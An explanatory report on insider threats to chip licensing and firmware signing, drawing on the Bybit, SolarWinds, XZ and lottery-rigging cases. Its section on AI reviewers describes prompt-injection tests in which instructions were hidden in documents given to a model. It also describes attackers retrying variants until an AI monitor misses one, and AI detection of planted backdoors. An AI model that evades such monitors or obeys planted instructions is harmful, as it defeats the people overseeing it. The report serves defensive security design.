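On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion in ether from Bybit, a Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The wallet released funds only with several signatures. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), three of the six authorized people signed the transaction.

Bybit's signers prepared transactions on a website run by a supplier, Safe{Wallet}. Hackers working for North Korea broke into the supplier's systems and avoided notice by working during a developer's normal hours, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. On February 19 they changed the website's code. The new code acted only on wallets at chosen addresses, so other customers would have seen nothing unusual.

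Two days later, Bybit's staff went to approve what looked like a routine transfer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how the website showed them the transfer they expected but gave them a different transaction to sign. That transaction handed control of the wallet to the thieves, who emptied it in less than three minutes (within 13 Ethereum blocks).

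On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits suspected that the attackers had compromised several signers' own devices (*The $1.5B Bybit Hack*, 2025). According to Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, forensic investigators later traced the problem to the supplier instead and found the altered code in the browser files of all three signers.

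The quorum worked as designed, since three authorized people agreed to sign, but it could not establish whether they knew what they were signing. Adding signers who used the same website would not have helped, and neither would a threshold signature, because the false display was a common-cause failure.

A firmware release has the same weakness. Suppose three people at a chipmaker approve an image through the same internal website. An insider who controls the website could show them the hash of the approved release and send the HSM the hash of an image without the license check. All three would insert their cards, and the signing log would show a properly approved release.

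The separate hash check suggested earlier would prevent this only if the approver's device shows exactly what it is about to sign and the approver compares the whole hash. People tend to check only the first and last few characters, and a modern graphics card could, within seconds, find a variant of a file whose hash matches eight characters of the original's. Even a full match shows only that the image is the approved one. Confirming that it was built from the reviewed code requires a separate check, such as a reproducible build.

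### Where each approach is stronger

The best argument for procedure is that people can notice things no one programmed a system to detect. A witness can ask why a release is so urgent, or why its description doesn't mention a change to the license check. Procedure also works with any signature method and is easy for an auditor to follow. But it relies on people being willing to stop a signing when their boss is waiting.

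Cryptography is harder to bypass than procedure when someone wants to make an exception. A manager can tell a witness to go home, but cannot sign with two key shares when the system requires three. The people holding the shares can also be in different countries, which makes it harder for a gang to threaten enough of them at once. But threshold signing software is more complicated than an ordinary HSM, and a mistake in it could expose the key.

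Within one company, an HSM quorum already provides much of this benefit, especially if changing its settings requires the same quorum. Threshold signing would add less, because the same department would probably manage all the shares and buy the same software for them. It helps more when the holders do not trust one another, such as a chipmaker and a regulator that must jointly approve firmware. Each could keep its share on its own equipment and check the release with its own software, so neither would have to trust the other's HSM.

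## Where can people approve licenses when there are millions of chips?

Several people can examine every firmware release because releases are infrequent, but operating licenses are issued far more often. If five million chips each needed a new license every 90 days, the issuer would have to sign about 55,600 a day. If two people each spent two minutes on every license, the issuer would need 463 full-time staff working seven days a week, or nearly 650 with weekends off. With seven-day licenses, like Petrie's sample, it would need almost 6,000 people working every day.

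The issuer could probably afford the smaller number. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, 650 people would cost about $20 per chip, a tiny fraction of the chip's price. The bigger problem is that their reviews would be almost meaningless. Each reviewer would approve 240 renewals a day, nearly all of them proper. If one in 10,000 was improper, a reviewer would see one about every 42 working days. Two minutes is long enough to compare a chip's identity with the customer record, but a computer does that better, and the comparison wouldn't catch a false entry in the record.

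### People who approve all day

Experiments suggest that these reviewers would soon stop looking. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them, and they approved 97% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer of license renewals would reach 50 requests in under two hours.

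Anthropic was arguing for replacing these approvals with its own automatic reviewer. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. A licensing officer whose job was at stake might do better.

The officer would probably also see a recommendation from the licensing system, which creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

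Training does not reliably prevent this. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically received six fictitious cases. Half of them could consult ChatGPT advice that contained deliberate errors in three cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis than the doctors with error-free advice.

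However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified four studies that found no automation bias, all of which tested experts on tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that did find the bias tested online workers with no stake in the result.

Hospitals have a related problem with drug warnings. Doctors override a median of 87% of warnings about drug interactions, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. One medical center's system produced 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them insignificant. An override can therefore be the right decision, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out. But staff who are used to correctly dismissing most alerts may also dismiss one that matters.

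### Making a refusal easier

The design of the approval screen also matters. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly suffered. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, but it was only £0.75.

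Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules. Spotting a front company's application is more like catching the second kind of error, because every field may be filled in correctly. A licensing system also should not let reviewers approve with a single click but require a written explanation to refuse. It could ask for a short reason in both cases.

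Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that could look harmless until the reviewer considered what had happened before. In one example, an AI agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but the file contains data that the user had said to keep private. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them on improper requests:

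| What the screen showed | Improper requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original rule and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. More information clearly helped, but people still approved about a quarter of the improper requests on the best screen. For chips, the equivalent screen would show how many the customer would have after a request for 200 more, and whether its data center has enough power for all of them.

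People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste rather than safety. Even so, it makes sense for people to decide whether a customer should have 1,000 licensed chips, and for software to issue the licenses.

### How Let's Encrypt issues certificates

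The certificate authority Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016, according to ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs it. It now issues six to ten million a day (Let's Encrypt, *How We Built a Data Warehouse Using ClickHouse*, 2026). That is more than 100 times the load in the chip example, and software does the routine checking.

When someone requests a certificate for a website, Let's Encrypt sends a challenge that only a person who controls the site's name should be able to answer. It checks the answer from several places on the internet, so an attacker who has diverted traffic in one region should fail. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) reports a plan to increase the checks from five to seven in November 2026. The main data center and a quorum of the other locations must receive the right answer.

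A license server could check that a chip appears in the shipping records, that no other customer has licensed it, and that the customer is within its limit. But no automatic check can prove that a customer is not a front for someone else. A person has to judge that, though only once per customer and again when something about the customer changes.

Let's Encrypt also limits how fast it issues certificates. Under its *Rate Limits*, one registered domain can get 50 new certificates a week, and one account can place 300 orders every three hours. A customer that needs more must fill in a form and wait a few weeks. The limit of five certificates a week for the exact same set of names has no exceptions. These limits exist to share capacity fairly, so a license issuer worried about corrupt staff would have to choose its own numbers.

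Renewals through the preferred method are exempt from all limits if the old certificate has not already been replaced this way and the new one shares at least one name with it. A certificate can cover 100 names, so up to 99 new names could be added without counting toward the limits. This is fairly safe for websites because software still has to confirm that the applicant controls each name. A license issuer should exempt a renewal only if it is for the same chip and the same customer.

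### Three million certificates and one skipped check

Automation also lets a single mistake spread widely. A domain name's owner can publish a record listing the authorities that may issue certificates for it. Let's Encrypt must check that record before issuing a certificate, but in 2020 it found that its software sometimes skipped the check. Its director, Josh Aas, blamed an update to a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off (quoted in Techrights, 2020).

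The bug affected 3,048,289 certificates, or 2.6% of those in use, according to Security Affairs' *Let’s Encrypt CA is revoking over 3 Million TLS certificates*. It had probably been there since July 25, 2019, seven months before Let's Encrypt confirmed it on February 29, 2020. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates within two minutes of confirming the bug and had a fix working about two hours later.

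Very few of the certificates were for names whose owners had forbidden them. SecurityWeek reports that the replaced certificates included 445 of these and 1,706,505 others. Let's Encrypt planned to revoke the remaining certificates, about 1.3 million, only where this would not disrupt websites.

A similar bug in a license server could issue licenses to chips that should not have them. At 55,600 licenses a day, the server would issue about 12 million in seven months, more than two for every chip. The issuer could not easily cancel them, because a chip that works offline would not receive the cancellation.

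A supplier can also introduce a fault. In April 2026, a vendor's component led to a mass revocation at another authority, SSL.com, according to its *Compliance Update* (2026). The company said that the component broke a rule about how to carry out checks, but that the results were correct.

### Decisions that people can still make

Human approval is most useful for decisions that are rare, cover many chips, and depend on facts that software cannot confirm. Seven decisions fit this description reasonably well. In the table, a quota is the number of chips a customer may hold licenses for at one time.

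| Decision | Who approves | What they must see | Damage from one wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting a customer | A licensing officer and a compliance analyst with different managers | Who owns and funds the company; an inspection report that the applicant did not arrange | Every chip in the starting quota |
| Setting a quota | The same two roles, plus an independent inspector for large quotas | The new total, delivery records and the site's power supply | Every chip in the increase |
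| Changing the issuing rules | Engineering and compliance, and the regulator if there is one | The old and new rules, and which of last month's requests would have had a different result | Potentially all five million chips |
| Granting an exception | Two officers who did not handle the request | The rule they are waiving, the end date and the customer's earlier exceptions | The named chips, until the exception ends |
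| Raising a rate limit | Two people outside the sales department | Recent use and the most that the new limit would allow before the next review | The extra licenses per day, multiplied by the days until someone notices |
| Releasing software for the issuing system | Two release managers | Proof that the reviewed code produced this version, and tests in which improper requests fail | Potentially every license until someone notices, about 55,600 a day |
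| Using an emergency override | Two people on call, with a later review by a third | The fault, the list of chips and the time limit | Every chip on the list, until the extension ends |

Suppose the five million chips belong to 2,000 customers that each request a new quota four times a year, and another 500 companies apply to join each year. That makes 8,500 decisions a year, or 34 per working day. With a staff of about nine, two people could each spend an hour on every decision. That time helps only if the reviewers use it to obtain independent evidence. In the Taiwan case, prosecutors say that a site visit took place but an insider reported a false result.

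An emergency override should be separate from an emergency stop. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates on May 8, 2026 because of a fault in some of its own authority certificates, and resumed after two hours and 28 minutes (Taylor 2026, *Let's Encrypt Is Down. Renewals Are Next*). A license issuer could let any one person on call stop the system but require two people to restart it.

How long a stop could safely last depends on the length of the licenses. ISRG (2025) advises websites that don't use its automatic renewal signal to renew certificates about two-thirds of the way through their life. A customer that did the same with chip licenses would have 30 days left when it renewed a 90-day license, but little more than two with a seven-day license. If a stop lasted longer, the override could give a few extra days to chips that already had licenses, without licensing new chips. Staff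 should practice this. Let's Encrypt runs a yearly drill, as Mozilla requires, in which it pretends to have issued faulty certificates and revokes them on a test system (Let's Encrypt, 2026).

### How much a cap limits the loss

Suppose a corrupt officer gets a false customer past the second approver, and the buyer has 10,000 idle chips. Someone discovers the fraud after 14 days. Each day of use is worth about $33 per chip, as in the earlier model of the bribe. The loss is largest if every chip renewed its license just before the discovery, because each chip then runs for a full term afterward.

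| Limits on new chips | Chips licensed | Loss by discovery | Total with 90-day licenses | Total with 7-day licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | $4.6 million | $34 million | $6.9 million |
| 1,000 per customer; one false customer | 1,000 | $0.5 million | $3.4 million | $0.7 million |
| 1,000 per customer; ten false customers | 10,000 | $4.6 million | $34 million | $6.9 million |
| 1,000 per customer and 200 per officer per day; three false customers | 2,800 | $0.7 million | $9.0 million | $1.3 million |

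As the third row shows, a cap per customer achieves nothing without a cap on each officer's total. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found the same weakness in tests of AI agents that make payments. Splitting a payment into small pieces always worked unless there was a limit on the total, which stopped it every time.

With 90-day licenses, most of the loss comes after the discovery. Seven-day licenses and both caps reduce the total to $1.3 million. This is more than the $1 million minimum bribe for one insider in the earlier model, but less than the $2 million for two.

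Large legitimate orders would exceed these caps. A cloud company that bought 100,000 chips would lose about $3.3 million for each day they sat idle, while a false approval for that many could cost $342 million if licenses last 90 days. The issuer could inspect the site before the chips arrive, license the first 1,000, and license the rest in stages as inspectors count them.

The people the caps restrain must also be unable to change or bypass them. If the license server enforces the caps, its operator could raise them or skip the check. A separate system in front of the HSM should enforce them instead, and changing its settings should take two people. That system could also limit the whole service's daily signatures. A limit of 70,000, for example, would leave an insider who controlled the entire license server room for about 14,400 improper signatures on an average day.

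### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer could examine every request. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its performance did not decline during long sessions. For chips, such a reviewer might compare an application with company registers and delivery records, or detect that several supposedly separate customers share an address.

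Adding a person helped surprisingly little. The AI missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, they would probably have caught about 16. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognize, so their reviews were not fully independent.

How the issuer combines the two decisions matters much more. Requiring approval from both the AI and the person would have blocked 943 of the commands (90%), while accepting approval from either would have blocked only 137 (13%). An AI reviewer should therefore be able to stop a request or send it for closer examination, but its approval should never replace a required human approval.

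The person should also record a decision before seeing the AI's. Otherwise they may copy the AI's decision, as the radiologists often did. Two AI reviewers can also make the same mistake if they use the same model or the same false customer record.

An insider would also try to fool the AI. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's reviewer with artificial attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an insider who tried 20 versions of a request would have a 77% chance of getting at least one through. The issuer should count refused requests, investigate repeated refusals, and bar licensing staff from running private tests on the reviewer.

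A buyer could hide instructions to the AI in the application documents. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test this kind of attack, made 720 attempts against Anthropic's models with the automatic reviewer on, and none succeeded. 5.8% of attempts succeeded against an OpenAI model with a similar reviewer. These tests involved programming assistants, so a licensing system would need its own tests.

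False alarms would limit how widely the issuer could use an AI reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of renewals, staff would receive about 556 alerts a day, almost all about honest customers, and might start dismissing them the way doctors dismiss drug warnings. If it instead reviewed the 34 customer decisions made each day, the same error rate would produce about one false alarm every three days, which staff could investigate properly.

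## What if the malicious change is made before the code reaches the signers?

The people who approve a firmware release rarely read the firmware. They see a hash and a ticket, which is an entry in the company's tracking system that lists the changes, tests and reviewers. If someone tampered with the code earlier, the hash will match the tampered file, and honest people may have filled in the whole ticket. Bybit's signers approved a transfer because their screens showed false information, but in this case even accurate screens would not reveal the tampering.

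The fault could be in the source code or in the compiler, which translates source code into instructions a chip can run. It could also enter on the build server, or through an exemption for laboratory chips that also covers other chips.

A harmful change can be tiny. In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip accepts an operating license only if its number is higher than any the chip has already used. Suppose an engineer changes "higher than" to "at least as high as", which takes one extra character in most programming languages. The chip would then accept its latest license again each time that license ran out, so a seven-day license would last for the life of the chip. A reviewer who noticed the change would probably assume it was an accidental mistake.

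Someone tried a similar trick on the Linux operating system in 2003. They changed a copy of its source code, adding a line with one equals sign where a comparison needs two. The line looked like a check for administrator rights, but it granted them. Developers caught the change because the copy no longer matched the main version.

### Thompson's compiler

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that even perfect source code can produce a sabotaged program. Ken Thompson was one of the creators of the Unix operating system, and his method had three steps:

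1. He altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that worked for any account. The login program's source code stayed clean, but anyone reading the compiler's source code would have seen the trick.
2. He added a second alteration. Whenever the compiler compiled its own source code, it put both alterations into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this version once, installed it as the official compiler, and deleted both alterations from the source code. From then on, clean source code produced a sabotaged compiler, which produced a sabotaged login program.

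Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against an untrustworthy compiler. According to *Trusting Trust*, a programmer's notes on the lecture, he carried out the attack inside his organization, and a colleague discovered it because a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself.

Criminals have since used tampered programming tools. *Ken Thompson* (2016), a developer's blog post, cites Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015. At a chipmaker, the engineer who maintains the compiler could use it to disable the license check without changing the firmware's source code. The tampered compiler would have to recognize the code it targets, though, so rewriting the license check might defeat the attack.

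### The programmer who rigged the lottery

In 2003, Eddie Tipton joined the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for American state lotteries, and he became its head of information security. He wrote the software that drew the winning numbers, and he built the computers that ran it and often helped install them, according to Houston Press. In Iowa, the computers stood in a glass-walled room under video surveillance. They had no internet connection, and their cases had dual locks. Only four people held keys.

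The software was supposed to start each draw from a random number based on a radiation measurement. Forgrave explains in *The man who cracked the lottery* that Tipton's extra code made it start from a predetermined number instead on three dates a year, if the draw fell on a Wednesday or Saturday evening. That left a few hundred possible results in a game that should have had almost 11 million. Before such a draw, Tipton set a test computer to the right date, ran the program repeatedly and wrote down the results for his brother or a friend to play.

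The locks and cameras protected the computers from tampering in the draw room, but Tipton had put the flaw into the software. Prosecutors did not know this at his first trial, where they argued that he had installed malware from a memory stick while two colleagues were in the room. The jury convicted him. Testing the numbers drawn on ordinary days would not have revealed the flaw, because those numbers were random.

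An outside firm also checked the software, but the records suggest that the rigged code was installed after that check, at least on the machine that investigators examined. ABA Journal reports that an investigator said so in an affidavit, and Sophos reports that the rigged file had two blocks of code that were missing from the audited one. People often describe the case as one of rigged code that passed certification, but if the records are right, the auditors may have done their job, and nobody compared the installed file with the one they had approved.

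Tipton rigged his first draw in 2005. Investigators did not find the code until January 2016. By then, colleagues had recognized his voice in a video of a man buying a winning ticket, and Wisconsin officials had found an old draw computer in storage. When investigators reran past draws on that computer, they got the same winning numbers. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a sentence of up to 25 years. Even then, according to CBS News, he said he had believed he was taking advantage of a loophole and had not thought it illegal.

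A corrupt firmware engineer could use the same kind of trigger. The license check could work on every chip in the test laboratory but skip chips whose identity numbers fit a certain pattern. The release test suggested earlier, which checks that the restriction still works, would then pass.

### SolarWinds: clean source, altered build

SolarWinds, an American software company, sold Orion, a network management product, to many large companies and government agencies. Attackers first got into its development systems on September 4, 2019, and soon began testing ways to insert code into Orion, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The Hacker News (2021) reports early evidence that by October they had compromised the systems used to build and sign Orion.

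CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool the attackers left on a build server. Every second, it checked whether the server had started building Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. It made the swap only if the original file had the expected hash, because replacing a different version might have broken the build and alerted the developers. The added code also turned off compiler warnings about itself.

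Reviewers could have read every line in SolarWinds' code library without finding the backdoor. The company signed the finished updates as usual, and about 18,000 customers received them. The attackers chose only a few hundred of these customers for further malware, according to SecurityWeek. SC Media reports that two customer inquiries appeared, in hindsight, to be related to the attack. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating its own breach.

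A dishonest build administrator at a chipmaker would already have the access that the SolarWinds attackers had to steal, and would know which changes might cause a build to fail.

### XZ Utils: a helpful maintainer

XZ Utils is a free data compression package that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it diligently for over two years and became a maintainer, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). As a maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone's approval, The Intercept (2024) reports.

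In early 2024 Tan's account released two versions with a backdoor. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the backdoor had two parts. Most of it was disguised as test data in the project's public repository. The script that activated it was only in the release archives, the packages that Linux distributors download, so a reviewer reading the repository would not have seen the trigger. The script also stayed inactive unless it detected a build for certain Linux systems, which probably made the backdoor harder for investigators to reproduce.

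Andres Freund, who said he was not a security researcher, noticed that logins to a test system were using too much computing power, and that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also saw errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory, and traced both problems to XZ. By then the backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux and one regular distribution, openSUSE Tumbleweed, but he apparently caught it before anyone used it, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*.

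The release signatures offered no protection. In a reply to Freund, Liguori (2024) pointed out that the attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key.

Freund could investigate the half-second delay because the code was public. A smuggler whose chips stopped needing licenses would not report it, and few people inside a chipmaker would have both the access and the curiosity to look into such a small delay.

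### How often do reviewers find a planted flaw?

Experiments suggest that a single reviewer is not very reliable. In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and on average they found about 2.3. More experienced reviewers did not necessarily do better.

If each reviewer had an independent one-third chance of finding a flaw, at least one of two reviewers would find it 56% of the time, and at least one of three would find it 70% of the time. The real figures would probably be lower for a well-disguised flaw, because reviewers tend to miss the same hard-to-spot problems.

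Telling reviewers to look for security flaws also helps. Larissa Braz and colleagues tested 146 developers in 2021 on a common and supposedly easy flaw, a failure to check input. Sixty of them could not find it even after a warning that it was there. In a second experiment, with 150 people, asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a flaw. Adding a checklist did not clearly help further. A chipmaker could therefore assign one reviewer of each firmware change to look only for ways around the license check.

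These were the kinds of flaws that occur by accident, and most of the reviewers had no stake in the product. A controversial experiment on Linux came closer to sabotage. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send Linux developers patches with deliberate flaws. The Linux project's advisory board later concluded that the developers had rejected or ignored all the invalid patches. That is encouraging, but there were very few of these patches, and the false identities had not built up trust as Jia Tan had.

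### When AI writes most of the code

Reviewers also have much more to read than they did in those experiments. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company where the technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, AI had helped write about 90% of their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect.

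| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than their percentage, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

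The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not seem to need more fixes afterward. But He and colleagues did not plant any flaws, and nobody would have a reason to reverse a backdoor that works as intended.

The company made business software, and a chipmaker would presumably review its boot code more carefully. The same pressure could still affect that review, because a firmware release may combine security code with large amounts of ordinary code. A corrupt engineer can also now claim that AI wrote the extra character in the license check if someone finds it.

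### AI that looks for backdoors

AI systems can read every change and find many planted flaws. In 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest in which automated systems searched large open-source programs for planted flaws. The seven finalists together found 54, more than three-quarters of the total, and fixed 43. These flaws generally made a program crash or misuse memory, which a testing tool can confirm. A chip that runs without a license does not crash, so the reviewer has to know which operations the chip was supposed to block.

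Finding a backdoor in a compiled program is harder, because the compiler removes most of the names and comments that explain what the code does. In February 2026 the software company Quesma hid backdoors in compiled programs and gave AI models tools to examine them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. Most models also reported backdoors in clean programs. Newer models would probably do much better. False alarms matter less for firmware than for license renewals, because there are so few firmware releases to check.

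A chipmaker can hardly stop firmware engineers from using AI review tools in private, so an insider could keep rewriting a sabotaged change until it passed. The company could reserve one AI reviewer, with a different model and instructions, for the release team alone. That reviewer would send its findings to someone outside the firmware department.

### Mandatory review and the SLSA levels

Jia Tan could add code alone, so an obvious remedy is to require a second person to approve every change. Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, goes further. Its *Gaming Device Control Programs* bans cheat code in gaming machines and requires people not directly involved in a machine's development to certify a review of its source code. The AGCO decides case by case whether later modifications need another review. Tipton's case suggests that a chipmaker should review every change to security code, however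 small.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, sets out requirements for source code and for builds. Each level adds to the one before:

| Level | Main requirement | What one insider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | A version control system holds the code | Alter the code and its history |
| Source 2 | The system preserves the history and who changed what | Make a harmful change openly and hope that nobody looks |
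| Source 3 | The system enforces the company's own rules for changes | Anything those rules allow |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | Get a disguised flaw past one colleague |
| Build 1 | Each build comes with a record of how the company made it | Falsify the record |
| Build 2 | A dedicated build service creates and signs the record | Interfere with the build from another job on the service |
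| Build 3 | The service isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from them | Tamper with the service as its administrator |

At Source 4, the author can count as one of the two people, so a change may have only one independent reviewer. A chipmaker could reasonably require two reviewers besides the author for the license check and the secure boot code.

Build records would have helped with XZ, because they could have shown that the release archives did not come directly from the public code. They would have been less useful at SolarWinds if the attackers also controlled the service that made the records.

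### Two builds that must match

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file, down to the last bit. Ordinary builds often differ because the compiler includes the time or the name of a folder, so engineers first have to remove such differences. Two teams can then check each other before anyone signs:

1. A release manager fixes the exact version of the source code and of every tool.
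2. Two teams with different administrators download both and build the firmware on separate computers.
3. Each team sends the hash of its result directly to the approvers, without seeing the other team's.
4. The approvers compare both hashes with the one that the HSM is about to sign. Any difference stops the release until someone explains it.

Having a second team build the code separately and compare the results should have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, provided the attackers had not reached both build servers. SolarWinds later adopted a similar approach, with parallel builds in separate environments. Comparing the installed file with a build from the audited source would also have exposed Tipton's later additions. A second build would have exposed the XZ backdoor only if the second team had used the public code repository rather than the release archive.

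But if both teams use the same sabotaged compiler, their hashes will match and both files will be bad. David A. Wheeler developed a remedy called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, unrelated compiler. The second compiler compiles the main compiler's source code, and the resulting program then compiles that source code again. If nobody has tampered with the main compiler, the final file should be identical to the one it produces when it compiles itself. Thompson's trick would make the two files differ, unless the second compiler contained it too.

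Matching builds prove only that the image came from the stated source code. If an engineer has put the extra character into the license check in that code, both teams' builds will contain it.

### Proving that the license check works

Formal verification can catch such a character. Engineers write a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and then construct a mathematical proof that the program always does it. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Testing every possible license number of 64 binary digits would take almost 600 years at a billion numbers a second, but a proof covers them all, including the rare values that an insider might choose as a trigger.

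Nvidia began testing SPARK, a programming language designed for such proofs, in 2018 and has since used it for some of its security-critical firmware. SPARK's basic proofs show that a program cannot crash in certain ways or use memory it shouldn't. To show that firmware enforces a licensing rule, engineers would also have to write out the rule in full and prove that the code follows it.

The main obstacle to verification has been the work it takes. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, a realistic compiler that researchers have verified. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny (2025).

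AI is quickly reducing the effort that formal verification takes. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. One set of proofs shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such proofs are valuable, but firmware with no memory errors could still ignore an expired license.

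Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. An AI can make mistakes while writing the proof, because the checker will reject an invalid one. The difficulty then moves to the specification. Suppose it says:

*The license-checking function adds cycles to the meter only if the signature is valid, the chip's identity matches, the license number is higher than any used before, and the allowance is below the maximum.*

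The proof would expose the change to "at least as high as". But it would not cover a separate maintenance command that fills the meter directly, because the specification describes only one function. A stronger specification would require that nothing in the firmware can add cycles unless those conditions hold. An insider who writes the specification could choose the weaker wording, and it would look like an oversight.

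SPARK also lets engineers exclude parts of a program from the proof or add assumptions that the checker accepts without proof. Both have legitimate uses, such as in code that controls hardware directly, but an insider could use either to hide a malicious change. The proof also depends on the chip's circuitry and the compiler, so the two separate builds are still necessary.

The rules for a license check might fit on a page or two, which people can read carefully, whereas the firmware could run to many thousands of lines. Two engineers from different departments, and a regulator if there is one, could approve every change to the specification and every exclusion from the proof. If someone later finds a flaw in the license check, the company should also re-examine other changes by the engineer who introduced it, even if the flaw looks innocent, because the company often won't be able to tell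 whether it was deliberate.

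## Which records would reveal a misused signature?

If an improper request gets past the reviewers and approvers, the company might still notice the signature afterward in the signing log. But an administrator who misuses a signing system can often edit its records too, as Brad Pearce did at Avaya.

DigiNotar, the Dutch certificate authority that attackers broke into in 2011, kept its logs on the same servers that issued its certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) found that the intruder had full control of all eight servers and had tampered with the records. Suspicious entries could therefore point to misuse, but a log without them didn't rule it out. The intruder could use a private key only after staff had activated it with a smart card, but DigiNotar had almost no records of when staff had activated the keys. Nobody could rule out further false certificates,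 so industry standards required DigiNotar to revoke every certificate from the affected authorities. A chipmaker with logs like these might have to replace its key on every chip.

### Chaining the entries

An entry for an operating license might contain a serial number, the time, the requester, the approval it relies on, the license's hash and the HSM's running count of signatures. The system makes tampering evident by adding a chain value, which is a hash of the new entry together with the previous chain value.

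In this toy version, a two-digit number represents each entry. Each "hash" is the remainder when ten times the previous chain value, plus the entry, is divided by 97. The chain starts at 0.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. License for an approved chip | 12 | 10 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. License for a smuggled chip | 30 | 10 × 12 + 30 = 150 | 53 |
| 3. License for another approved chip | 45 | 10 × 53 + 45 = 575 | 90 |

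Suppose an insider deletes entry 2. Entry 3 now follows entry 1, and 10 × 12 + 45 = 165 leaves a remainder of 68, which doesn't match the recorded 90. The insider can fix that by replacing 90 with 68. The shortened log is then consistent, and only someone who kept a copy of the 53 or the 90 where the insider couldn't reach it can tell that the log has changed.

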